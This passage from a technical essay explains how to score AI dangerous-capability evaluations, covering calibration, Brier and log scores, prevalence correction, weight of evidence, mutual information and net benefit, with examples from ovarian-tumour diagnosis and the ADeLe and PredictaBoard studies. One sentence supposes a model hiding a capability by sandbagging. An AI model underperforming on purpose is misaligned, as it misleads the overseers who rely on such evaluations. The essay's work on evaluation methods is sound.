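The developer in the first section tuned the test from the running example on a sample of half cases and half controls. That test gives every positive an 80% probability of being a case and every negative a 20% probability, but among the 1,000 models only 31% of the 260 positives and 2.7% of the 740 negatives are cases.

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap between stated and observed, with each group weighted by its size:

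$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\left|\bar p_g-\bar y_g\right|$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of models in group $g$, $\bar p_g$ is their average stated probability and $\bar y_g$ is the share that are cases. For this developer the formula gives 0.26 × 0.49 + 0.74 × 0.17, or 0.256, so the stated probabilities are off by almost 26 percentage points on average.

ECE depends on how the evaluator forms the groups, since errors in opposite directions within one group cancel. A smoothed version avoids the groups but depends on the smoothing method. Neither number shows whether the probabilities are too high or too low, which is one reason Van Calster and colleagues prefer the curve itself, with confidence intervals. They also advise against the older habit of running a significance test for calibration, because the test may miss bad probabilities in a small sample and will detect errors too small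 to matter in a very large one.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a case and 0 for a control:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. If all the models in a group have the same stated probability, the score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_g\frac{n_g}{n}(\bar p_g-\bar y_g)^2-\sum_g\frac{n_g}{n}(\bar y_g-\bar y)^2+\bar y(1-\bar y)$$

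The first sum is miscalibration. The second, *resolution*, measures how far the groups' shares of cases are from the overall share $\bar y$, so better separation raises it and lowers the score. The last term is the uncertainty before any test, which depends only on prevalence. For the developer above, the score is 0.085 − 0.015 + 0.090 = 0.160.

A forecaster who ignored the test and reported 10% for every model would score 0.090, which is better than the developer's score. The test is still informative, because if the developer reported 31% and 2.7% instead, the probabilities would be calibrated and the score would fall to 0.075.

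The uncertainty term makes raw Brier scores hard to compare across groups with different prevalences. A forecaster who knows nothing about individual models and reports the prevalence for every one scores 0.25 when half the models are cases and 0.0099 when 1% are. The *scaled Brier score* corrects for this by dividing the raw score by that forecaster's score and subtracting the result from one. Perfect predictions then score 1, and reporting the prevalence scores 0. The developer's original probabilities score −0.78, and the corrected ones score 0.17.

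The *log score*, also called log loss or cross-entropy, charges each prediction the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true:

$$\text{Log score}=-\frac1n\sum_i\left[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the log score is 0.50 for the developer, 0.33 for the forecaster who always reports 10%, and 0.25 for the corrected probabilities. The Brier score gives the same order, but the log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If an evaluator reports a 0.1% probability that a model is a case and the model is one, the mistake adds 0.998 to the Brier total, close to the maximum of 1, and 6.9 to the log total. If the evaluator had reported 0%, it would add infinity to the log total. This heavier penalty suits evaluations for dangerous capabilities, where a confident false assurance is the worst error, but it also means that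 a single model can dominate the average.

### A forecaster who gains by misreporting

Both scores are *strictly proper*, meaning that only the true probability gets the best expected score. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the stated probability and the outcome, is not proper.

Suppose a forecaster knows that a model has a 30% chance of being a case. If the forecaster reports $q$, the expected absolute error is $0.3(1-q)+0.7q$, or $0.3+0.4q$, which is smallest when $q$ is 0. The table gives the expected scores for four possible reports, and lower is better in every column:

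| Reported probability | Absolute error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 30% (the truth) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

If a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, a forecaster scored by absolute error does best by reporting 0%. If a company rewarded its evaluators this way, they would report 0% for every such model, even though about 30% of them would be dangerous. The Brier score removes this incentive. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster reports $q$, the expected Brier score is $p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$, which is lowest, and therefore best, when $q=p$.

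Improper measures can also mislead people who aren't trying to game them. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the ADNEX model by fitting a logistic regression to its log odds, a method that machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling. Every strictly proper measure improved. But at the usual 10% threshold for advanced surgery, almost all the summary measures of classification, which include accuracy and F1, got markedly worse, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have kept the original model despite its worse probabilities.

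### Good calibration without separation, and the reverse

The forecaster who reports 10% for all 1,000 models has perfect mean calibration and an ECE of zero, because exactly 10% of the models are cases. But every case gets the same score as every control, so the AUROC is 0.5. A low ECE alone therefore doesn't show that an evaluation can tell cases from controls, and a developer who optimised only ECE could end up with an evaluation that gives every model the same probability.

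ADNEX was good at separating women with cancer from those without, with an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. Recalibration brought its calibration curve closer to the diagonal but did not change its AUROC, because the women stayed in the same order of predicted risk.

Poor calibration and poor separation need different remedies. An evaluator can often correct calibration by fitting two numbers to some labelled data, but improving separation requires a better test or more information about each model. The labels used to correct calibration must come from the population where the developer will apply the test, and for a new generation of AI models those labels may not exist yet. Van Calster and colleagues add that miscalibration is often a sign that researchers have misunderstood the setting, in which case adjusting the numbers would not correct the misunderstanding.

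### Correcting for an artificial mix of cases and controls

One cause of miscalibration needs no new labels to fix. Evaluators often assemble roughly equal numbers of cases and controls, because a random sample would contain too few of whichever is rarer. Logistic regression then treats the artificial mix as the real one. If cases make up a share $\rho$ of the sample and a share $\pi$ of the target population, the corrected probability $p'$ follows from

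$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\rho/(1-\rho)}$$

This is Bayes' rule in odds form, with the sample's odds replaced by the population's. When half the sample are cases, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is 1. A fitted probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. At 2% prevalence the population odds are 1 to 49, so the corrected odds are 4 to 49 and the probability is 4/53, or about 7.5%.

Correcting the logistic regression for prevalence changes only its intercept, which drops by 3.89 at 2% prevalence. AUROC therefore stays the same, so an evaluator could publish a test with an excellent AUROC without noticing that its "80%" should be 7.5%. At 10% prevalence, the same correction turns the earlier example's 80% and 20% into 31% and 2.7%, which is why the Brier score fell from 0.160 to 0.075.

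The correction assumes that cases and controls in the target population score like their counterparts in the sample. A sample of very strong cases and very weak controls violates this assumption. The fitted slope is then too steep for the ordinary models in between, and changing the intercept can't fix it. ADNEX's predictions were shifted uniformly and had nearly the right slope, which is close to the kind of error the correction could fix. A higher share of cancers among the women it was tested on than among those whose data were used to build it would produce such a shift, but other differences between the two groups could too.

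### When nobody knows the prevalence

An obvious objection to correcting probabilities for prevalence in AI is that the correction only replaces an artificial prevalence with a guess. A hospital can count how many of last year's tumours were malignant, but nobody can count how many of next year's models will be able to compromise a hardened browser. The share among past models is a poor substitute when capabilities are rising, since it could be zero until the first case. It is also unclear whether the population should be all released models, all frontier models, or every checkpoint that a developer might test.

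The objection is right about any single number, but an evaluator doesn't have to give one. The correction works for any assumed prevalence, so the evaluator can report results for a range and let readers use the value they find credible. For a test fitted on a half-and-half sample:

| Fitted probability | At 2% prevalence | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 31% | 63% |
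| 95% | 28% | 68% | 89% |
| 99% | 67% | 92% | 98% |

Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar approach to decisions, in which an analyst plots the expected loss from using a model at various assumed prevalences.

A decision often doesn't require an exact prevalence. With a fitted probability of 80%, a cautious developer who acts on probabilities above 5% should add the safeguard if prevalence is above 1.3%. A developer who acts only on probabilities above 50% should add it if prevalence is above 20%. People who can't agree on an exact prevalence may still agree on whether it is above 1.3%. If they can't, the range at least shows that they disagree about the starting assumption and that this test is too weak to settle the disagreement.

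Using a range of prevalences still assumes that new cases and controls will score like the old ones. A new kind of model might have the capability but score low, for instance by sandbagging. The best evidence on whether probabilities stay calibrated on unfamiliar material comes from predictions about single tasks, where labels are plentiful.

### ADeLe and predictions on new tasks

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict whether a language model would correctly answer a question it had not yet attempted. The "cases" here are questions that the model gets right. Their method, ADeLe, rates each question from 0 to 5 on how much it demands of each of 18 abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. In an example from Microsoft's summary, *ADeLe*, simple arithmetic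 would rate low on quantitative reasoning and an Olympiad-level proof much higher. GPT-4o assigned the ratings using written rubrics. The collection has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained an *assessor*, a separate predictor that estimates the model's probability of success on a question from the question's ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. This assessor was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They compared it with two assessors that use the question's wording instead of its ratings. One used GloVe, an older technique that turns words into lists of numbers, and the other was a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model.

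The ratings-based assessor's calibration curves were almost on the diagonal for held-out questions of familiar kinds, and the other two assessors' curves were noticeably worse. The fine-tuned language model tended to make extreme predictions. It gave GPT-4o a chance of success above 90% on 8,040 questions and below 10% on 1,803, compared with 5,615 and 469 for the ratings-based assessor.

The gap was also large on unfamiliar material. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post about the preprint by one of its co-authors, gives an ECE of 0.022 for the ratings-based assessor and 0.075 for the fine-tuned language model. The ratings-based assessor's AUROC was only marginally better, so comparing the two by AUROC alone would have missed a more than threefold difference in calibration error. The 0.022 is probably for new tasks, not whole new benchmarks. In the paper's supplement, six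 other versions of the ratings-based assessor have average ECEs of 0.022 to 0.045 on new tasks and 0.042 to 0.089 on new benchmarks.

The supplement contains an even clearer example of equal ranking with unequal calibration. Zhou and colleagues also predicted success without training an assessor, using a fixed formula that compares a model's abilities with a question's demands and averages the results. For OpenAI's o1, one way of averaging gave an AUROC of 0.733 and an ECE of 0.312, while a slightly different one gave 0.734 and 0.071.

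Good calibration on familiar kinds of question also did not guarantee good calibration on new benchmarks. An assessor that used only three features of a question (how unusual it is, how long it would take and how hard it is to guess) had an average ECE of 0.006 on familiar kinds of question, better than the 0.010 of an assessor that used all the other ratings. On new benchmarks, the three-feature assessor's ECE rose to 0.089, while the other's rose only to 0.042. The three-feature assessor also had a lower AUROC in both settings. Its features probably captured how often models succeed on the familiar benchmarks, which is enough for good calibration on those benchmarks but may not carry over to new ones.

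Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, got weaker results with simpler assessors. They combined four ways of turning a question's text into numbers with three standard classifiers, and applied all twelve combinations to each of 41 language models, for 492 pairs. They trained the assessors on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. Even on held-out questions from that benchmark, most assessors did about as well as guessing at random or always predicting the model's average accuracy, and the best had AUROCs near 0.7. XGBoost did worse than the other two classifiers on a rescaled Brier score, which they take as a sign of poor calibration.

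They also measured the share of questions that a user could safely give to a model by accepting only those where the assessor predicts success. That share dropped sharply when they lowered the permitted error rate from 20% to 10%. It was lower still on a second benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the best pairs differed from those on MMLU-Pro.

By comparison, the ADeLe Team report an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. (Microsoft's summary gives an "accuracy" of about 88%, but this appears to be the AUROC, not the share of predictions that were right.) Part of the advantage over PredictaBoard may come from the choice of questions and not from the ratings. ADeLe pools 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty, so an assessor can put many pairs in the right order just by telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, whereas PredictaBoard's assessors had to rank questions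 within a single benchmark. The ADeLe Team concede that their collection dates from March 2025 and that much more powerful models have appeared since. A current model would solve many of those questions, so the assessors would need harder ones and a new calibration check.

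## Measuring separation in bits

Calibration alone does not make an evaluation informative. How far a result should move the probability that a model is a case depends on its likelihood ratio, and the logarithm of that ratio is the *weight of evidence*:

$$W=\log_2\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{case})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{control})}$$

With base-2 logarithms, $W$ is measured in bits. A result adds $W$ to the log odds of "case", so each bit in favour doubles the odds and each bit against halves them. In the running example, where sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4 and weighs 2 bits. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 1/4 and weighs −2 bits.

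The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the term "weight of evidence" in 1878, and Alan Turing arrived at the same quantity independently while working on the German Enigma cipher in 1940 and 1941. I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant, recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that the codebreakers entered weights of evidence on sheets printed in Banbury, so Turing named his unit the ban. Good thought a tenth of a ban, or a third of a bit, was about the smallest change in evidence that a person can sense. Turing also calculated the expected weight of evidence in advance to judge how well the procedure would work. An evaluator who wants to grade a test before using it needs the same kind of average.

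### Three quantities in the same unit

The weight of evidence belongs to a single result. To grade a whole test, take the weight in favour of the true status and average it over the results that cases get, then do the same for controls:

$$\Lambda_{\text{cases}}=\sum_r P(r\mid\text{case})\log_2\frac{P(r\mid\text{case})}{P(r\mid\text{control})}$$

$$\Lambda_{\text{controls}}=\sum_r P(r\mid\text{control})\log_2\frac{P(r\mid\text{control})}{P(r\mid\text{case})}$$

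The *expected weight of evidence*, Λ, is the mean of two averages, one for cases and one for controls. In the running example, 80% of cases get 2 bits in the right direction and 20% get 2 bits in the wrong direction, so the average for cases is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 bits. The average for controls is the same, so Λ is also 1.2 bits. The calculation doesn't use prevalence. Each of the two averages is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, and neither can be negative.

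*Mutual information* is the amount a user should expect to learn about case status at a given prevalence. It is calculated from *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a probability, which is large for unlikely events. At 10% prevalence, learning that a model is a case carries 3.32 bits of surprisal. After a positive result, the probability that the model is a case rises to 31%, and learning that it is one carries only 1.70 bits, so the result has provided 1.62 bits. If the model is a control, the positive result increases the surprisal of learning that by 0.38 bits. Since 31% of positives are cases and 69% are controls, a positive provides 0.31 × 1.62 − 0.69 × 0.38, or about 0.24 bits on average.

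The same calculation gives only 0.06 bits for a negative, which mostly confirms what everyone expected. Weighting the two results by how often they occur gives a mutual information of 0.105 bits. In general,

$$I=\sum_r P(r)\sum_y P(y\mid r)\log_2\frac{P(y\mid r)}{P(y)}$$

where $y$ is the true status, case or control. For the same test, mutual information is 0.28 bits at 50% prevalence and 0.012 bits at 1%.

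Good shows that the weight of evidence from a result equals the information it provides about one hypothesis minus the information it provides about the other. For the positive result above, that is 1.62 − (−0.38) = 2 bits. Prevalence affects both terms but cancels in the subtraction.

The information in a single result can differ from the drop in uncertainty. Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti (2022), in *Fifty years of Shannon information theory*, describe a dispute that began in 1990, when critics considered a positive result that raises the probability of disease from 10% to 90%. Uncertainty, measured as the expected surprisal or *entropy*, is 0.47 bits at both probabilities, so the critics concluded that information theory assigns no information to a result that would change any doctor's mind. Their mistake was to subtract one entropy from the other. Benish (1999), in *Relative Entropy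 as a Measure of Diagnostic Information*, proposed averaging the reductions in surprisal, weighted by the new probabilities, as in the example above. For the critics' case, this gives 2.5 bits. The two methods agree when averaged over all possible results, so mutual information is exactly the expected drop in entropy.

### McKeigue's case for Λ and Benish's for mutual information

McKeigue (2018), in *Quantifying performance of a diagnostic test as the expected information for discrimination*, argues that Λ should replace AUROC. Researchers can estimate Λ on an artificial mix of cases and controls and apply it to a population with a different prevalence. With a Λ of 3 bits, a typical result multiplies the odds in favor of the correct classification by eight, whereas it is not obvious from an AUROC of 0.925 how far to revise a probability. The contributions of independent tests to Λ also add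 up. McKeigue objects to mutual information because it is not additive in this way and because a figure measured at one prevalence does not apply at another.

Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, accepts that mutual information depends on prevalence, and counts the importance of the starting probability among the lessons of information theory. Uncertainty about case status is 1 bit when cases and controls are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits at 1% prevalence, and even a perfect test cannot provide more information than that. Saying that the test in the running example supplies 1.2 bits at 1% prevalence would therefore be badly misleading if "supplies" meant "tells the user".

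Mutual information also extends to more than two states. If a developer wants to know whether a model is below High, at High or at Critical capability, a single mutual information value covers all three, while a weight of evidence always compares one hypothesis with one alternative. Benish suggests that mutual information may be the better choice for summarizing a test's performance in a single index.

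Other researchers agree with him. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and Djulbegovic (2021), in *Research Synthesis of Information Theory Measures of Uncertainty*, propose mutual information as the single measure for pooling studies of diagnostic tests, and Casagrande and colleagues say the field has definitely accepted it. That seems too strong, because they also report that Good and a co-author proposed both mutual information and expected weight of evidence as candidates in the 1971 paper that brought information theory to diagnosis.

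A test's *channel capacity*, a term from communication theory, is the largest mutual information it can reach at any prevalence, so it can be reported without choosing a prevalence. Benish (2010), in *The Channel Capacity of a Binary Diagnostic Test*, derives it from sensitivity and specificity alone. It runs from 0 to 1 bit for a pass-or-fail test, and a test with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.89 has a capacity of only half a bit. The test in the running example reaches its capacity of 0.28 bits at 50% prevalence.

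Capacity is the mutual information at the prevalence where the test is most informative. The running test has a capacity of 0.28 bits, but it provides less than a twentieth of that where 1% of models are cases. Casagrande and colleagues favour an *information ratio*, which averages mutual information over all prevalences from 0 to 1 and divides by the same average for a perfect test. The running test scores 0.26. Three radiologists looking for prostate cancer that had spread, with sensitivities of 0.58 to 0.67 and specificities of 0.73 to 0.88, scored between 0.11 and 0.17. The ratio avoids relying on a single favourable prevalence, but it treats prevalences of 1%, 50% and 99% as equally likely.

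### When scores follow two bell curves

Λ has an exact relationship to AUROC in one model that statisticians use constantly. Suppose that the scores of controls follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of cases follow the same curve moved up by $d$. The ratio of the two curves' heights at a score $s$ gives the weight of evidence. In natural logarithms, it is

$$W(s)=\frac{s^2-(s-d)^2}{2}=ds-\frac{d^2}{2}$$

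The average score among cases is $d$, so their average weight is $d^2-d^2/2=d^2/2$. The average score among controls is 0, so their average weight is $-d^2/2$, which is the same amount in favour of the truth. Therefore

$$\Lambda=\frac{d^2}{2}$$

in natural units. Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts it to bits. The weight of evidence has a variance of $d^2$ in both groups, which is twice Λ.

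For AUROC, draw one case and one control at random. The difference between their scores has mean $d$ and variance 2, so the probability that the case scores higher is

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\Lambda}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Λ is again in natural units. The last two columns of this table follow from the mean and variance of the weight of evidence:

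| Λ (bits) | Distance $d$ | AUROC | Results that favour the wrong status | Results that favour it by more than 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.80 | 28% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.88 | 20% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 2.04 | 0.925 | 15% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 2.35 | 0.95 | 12% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.63 | 0.97 | 9% | 1.8% |

The first bit raises AUROC by 0.30 and the fifth by less than 0.02, so equal increases in AUROC can represent very different amounts of evidence. An AUROC of 0.7, which medical researchers sometimes accept as modest performance, corresponds to only 0.4 bits. McKeigue suggests thresholds of 1 bit for a moderate test and 3 bits for a good one. For screening whole populations, where cases are rare, he raises these to 3 bits and more than 5 bits in his lecture slides, *Quantifying predictive performance using the distributions of weight of evidence*.

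If the graded scores of the running example follow this model, the two means are 1.68 standard deviations apart and Λ is 2.04 bits. Scored as pass or fail, the example had 1.2 bits, so the cut-off loses about 40% of the evidence. Benish finds a similar loss in mutual information. With means one standard deviation apart and 20% prevalence, the graded score provides 0.106 bits and the best cut-off keeps 0.071.

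He also reworks data from 1981 on the exercise electrocardiogram, a heart test with six grades of result. Reducing the six grades to positive or negative loses roughly a third of the mutual information at most prevalences, and lowers Λ from 1.36 bits to 0.85. A developer that publishes only whether a model scored above or below a cut-off may be discarding a similar share of the evidence.

Real scores may not follow two equal bell curves. McKeigue expects something close to this because the weight of evidence becomes approximately normal when it is the sum of many small independent pieces, a result that goes back to the wartime codebreakers. The fit is good in one example from his slides, which uses data on 268 Native American women with diabetes and 500 without it. A predictive model had an AUROC of 0.838, which corresponds to 1.40 bits, and the averages were 1.39 bits among cases and 1.28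 among controls.

The tasks in a benchmark may not be independent, even if there are hundreds of them, and then the evidence from each can't simply be added up. If a model fails fifty tasks because it lacks one tool, the fifty failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

The formula for converting Λ to AUROC also fails when cases and controls have unequal spreads. Suppose the means in the running example stay the same but scores among cases spread out twice as widely, because some capable models are far above the threshold and others barely reach it or were poorly prompted. Λ hardly changes, at 2.09 bits, but AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.77, whereas the formula would give 0.89. The 2.09 bits is the average of 3.2 bits among cases and just under 1 bit among controls.

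### Why Λ needs two values

Tests A and B from the section on ranking have the same AUROC of 0.745, but A (sensitivity 0.50, specificity 0.99) is good for ruling a capability in and B (the same figures reversed) for ruling one out. Half of the cases pass test A, each with a weight of 5.64 bits, and the other half fail it with a weight of −0.99, so Λ among cases is 2.33 bits. Among controls, 99% fail with 0.99 bits in the right direction and 1% pass with 5.64 bits in the wrong one, which averages 0.92. For test B the two values change places. All the figures below, except AUROC, are in bits:

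| | Running test | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| Λ among cases | 1.20 | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| Λ among controls | 1.20 | 0.92 | 2.33 |
| Average Λ | 1.20 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Mutual information, 1% cases | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| Mutual information, 10% cases | 0.105 | 0.151 | 0.085 |
| Mutual information, 50% cases | 0.278 | 0.279 | 0.279 |
| Mutual information, 90% cases | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.151 |
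| Channel capacity | 0.278 | 0.286 | 0.286 |

A and B have the same average Λ (1.62 bits), AUROC and channel capacity, so none of these measures distinguishes them. An evaluator should report both divergences. Samawi, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Medical Diagnostics Accuracy and Cut-point Selection Criterion*, use the same divergences to describe a test's potential to rule a disease in or out before anyone takes the test.

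McKeigue's paper estimates Λ by averaging over everyone in the test data, while his slides average the mean among cases with the mean among controls. The two methods give the same result for the running test. For test A, the paper's method gives 1.62 bits when half the sample are cases and 1.06 bits when 10% are, so it brings back the dependence on prevalence that Λ was supposed to remove. The slides' method avoids this by giving the two groups equal weight.

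The table also helps settle the dispute. When cases are rare, mutual information is close to the prevalence multiplied by Λ among cases. At 1% prevalence, that product is 0.012 for the running test, 0.023 for A and 0.009 for B, compared with true values of 0.012, 0.022 and 0.009. The two are close because nearly all results then come from controls, so a control's result gives the user almost no new information, while a case's result provides nearly its full weight of evidence. When cases are very common, mutual information is close to the proportion of controls multiplied by Λ among controls.

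McKeigue's two values describe the test, and a user can estimate Benish's measure, mutual information, from them when cases are very rare or very common. Publishing the two values makes sense for an evaluator who does not know where others will apply the test. Mutual information is more useful to a developer with a particular population in mind. At 10% prevalence, such a developer should prefer test A to the running test because test A has higher mutual information, even though the running test has a higher AUROC.

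### What exaggeration does to the estimate

Evaluators usually estimate Λ from stated probabilities. For model $i$, with stated probability $p_i$, true status $y_i$ (1 for a case and 0 for a control) and prevalence $\pi$, the weight in favour of the truth is

$$w_i=(2y_i-1)\left[\log_2\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}-\log_2\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right]$$

The bracket is the shift in log odds that the evaluator attributes to the evaluation. Doubling every shift doubles every $w_i$ and therefore the estimate, so an evaluator can inflate Λ just by exaggerating the shifts.

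In the running example at 10% prevalence, doubling the shifts changes the stated probabilities from the correct 31% and 2.7% to 64% and 0.7%. The estimated Λ then rises from 1.2 to 2.4 bits, although the test is the same and its probabilities are now wrong. So Λ estimated this way is not a proper score. McKeigue says that the weight of evidence is not a scoring rule, and he compares predictive models by their log scores on fresh data.

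The log score does penalize the exaggeration, and by an amount that has an exact formula. Let $q(y\mid r)$ be the probability that the evaluator states for status $y$ after result $r$. The expected gain in log score over someone who always states the prevalence is

$$\sum_r P(r)\sum_y P(y\mid r)\log_2\frac{q(y\mid r)}{P(y)}=I-\sum_r P(r)\sum_y P(y\mid r)\log_2\frac{P(y\mid r)}{q(y\mid r)}$$

The right-hand side comes from multiplying and dividing the fraction inside the logarithm by the true probability $P(y\mid r)$ and separating the two parts. The first part is mutual information, the most that the test could provide. The second is a calibration penalty. It is another Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when the stated probabilities are right.

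In the next table, the first row gives the correct probabilities and the second the doubled shifts. The third is the developer from the section on calibration who never corrected for prevalence. All amounts are in bits, rounded, and the Λ column gives cases and controls equal weight:

| Stated after a positive | Stated after a negative | Estimated Λ | Calibration penalty | Gain in log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
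| 31% | 2.7% | 1.2 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 64% | 0.7% | 2.4 | 0.103 | 0.001 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.2 | 0.358 | −0.253 |

Doubling the shifts removes almost all of the gain, and the uncorrected developer makes a loss. The estimated Λ is still exactly 1.2 bits, because stating probabilities that are too high raises the average for cases by as much as it lowers the average for controls. This kind of miscalibration therefore leaves the estimate unchanged, although the other kind raises it.

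Benish gives a medical example of negative information. A screening test raises a patient's probability of cancer from 5% to 30%, and a better test then lowers it to 1%. Measured against the final 1%, the screening result provided −0.41 bits. Benish adds that the 30% estimate was not a mistake, since the patient did belong to a group in which 30% had cancer. Calibrated probabilities lose information on some individuals but gain it on average, whereas a calibration penalty is an average loss.

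We can check for exaggeration using the definition of Λ. A stated weight of 4 bits should be 16 times as likely for a case as for a control. With the doubled shifts, it is only 4 times as likely. McKeigue meets this requirement by adjusting the estimated distributions for cases and controls until their ratio agrees with the stated weight at every point. He also requires calibrated predictions and test data that were not used to fit them.

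Recalibrating the probabilities and scoring them again on fresh data shows whether a low gain in log score comes from a weak test or from poorly calibrated probabilities. Benish, Dalton and Dawson (2015), in *Quantifying Rank Order Discrimination in Units of Information*, instead propose a measure in bits that uses only the order of the stated probabilities. It can differ from AUROC on which of two sets of probabilities better separates cases from controls.

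### Small samples and confident errors

Unlike AUROC, Λ has no upper limit, so its estimate can be infinite when few models are labelled. Suppose an evaluator applies the running pass-or-fail test to six cases and six controls, and estimates the likelihood ratios from the counts. If no control passes, the estimated ratio for a pass is infinite, and so is the estimated Λ among cases. If no case fails, the estimated Λ among controls is infinite. At least one of these happens about 46% of the time with a test whose true Λ is 1.2 bits. With graded scores and logistic regression, the estimate is also infinite if the scores separate cases from controls perfectly.

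The standard fix is to add a small amount to every count, but Λ then depends on the amount. If all six cases pass and all six controls fail, adding a half to each count gives a Λ of 3.2 bits, and adding one gives 2.1 bits. That difference is larger than most differences between evaluations that anyone would want to measure.

A larger sample only partly solves this problem, because Λ depends heavily on rare results. Raising the specificity of test A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases Λ among cases from 2.33 to 3.98 bits, but telling those specificities apart takes at least hundreds of controls. Mutual information at 10% prevalence rises only from 0.15 to 0.18 bits, so an error in the estimated specificity affects it much less.

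A high Λ, even correctly estimated, does not rule out confident errors. In the bell-curve model with 4 bits, 12% of results favour the wrong status, and about 2% favour it by more than 8 to 1. If a model is a case and the developer initially gives that an even chance, such a result would lower the probability below 11%. Raising the separation from 2 to 5 bits halves the share of results that are wrong, but hardly changes the share that are wrong by more than 8 to 1, which is 1.9% at 2 bits and 1.8% at 5 bits.

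Good gives the reason in *Weight of Evidence* and credits it to Turing. The expected likelihood ratio in favour of a wrong hypothesis is always 1. In the running example, a control has a 20% chance of a result with a ratio of 4 towards "case" and an 80% chance of one with a ratio of 1/4, and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1. A better test gives most controls ratios close to zero, so the few ratios that wrongly favour "case" must be large enough to bring the average up to 1. McKeigue calls it disconcerting that a strong classifier, though seldom wrong, may be "wildly wrong" when it is.

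Bits also don't reflect which mistakes a test makes. Benish observes that news that a patient with a 50-50 chance of survival has died contains the same amount of information as news that a tossed coin came up heads. At 50% prevalence, the running test, test A and test B all provide 0.28 bits, but the running test misses 20% of cases, A misses 50% and B misses 1%. Those differences matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether to release a model without a safeguard.

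## Whether an evaluation improves decisions

To choose between tests like these, a developer has to say how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Suppose a model has probability $p$ of being a case, and the developer must decide whether to add a safeguard. Leaving it off does harm only if the model is a case, so the expected cost is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Adding it is a waste only if the model is a control, so the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{alarm}}$. The developer should add the safeguard when the first amount is larger than the second, which happens when $p$ is above

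$$p_t=\frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

This is the *threshold probability*. It is 1/50, or 2%, if a missed case is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if the two are equally bad. How bad each error is is measured relative to the right decision for that model, so $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the harm the safeguard would have prevented minus the inconvenience it would have caused.

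Only the ratio between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm matters, and people can reveal their ratio without assigning a value to either harm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

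### Net benefit

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, start from the total gain. Every true positive gains $C_{\text{miss}}$, because the safeguard prevents that harm, and every false positive loses $C_{\text{alarm}}$. Dividing the total by the number of models $n$ and by $C_{\text{miss}}$ leaves the *net benefit*:

$$\text{NB}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

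Net benefit is measured in true positives per model tested. A net benefit of 0.05 is equivalent to finding five cases in every hundred models with no false alarms. The formula has no separate term for missed cases, but each one lowers the number of true positives.

Never adding the safeguard has a net benefit of 0, and always adding it has a net benefit of $\pi-(1-\pi)\,p_t/(1-p_t)$, where $\pi$ is the prevalence. An evaluation improves decisions only if its net benefit is higher than both.

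For ADNEX, the ovarian-tumour model, a common threshold for advanced surgery is a 10% predicted risk of cancer, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer found. Van Calster and colleagues report that 578 of the 894 women had a predicted risk of at least 10%, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. The net benefit of using the model at this threshold is therefore 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.44. Advanced surgery for all 894 women would treat 434 cancers and 460 benign tumours, for a net benefit of 0.43.

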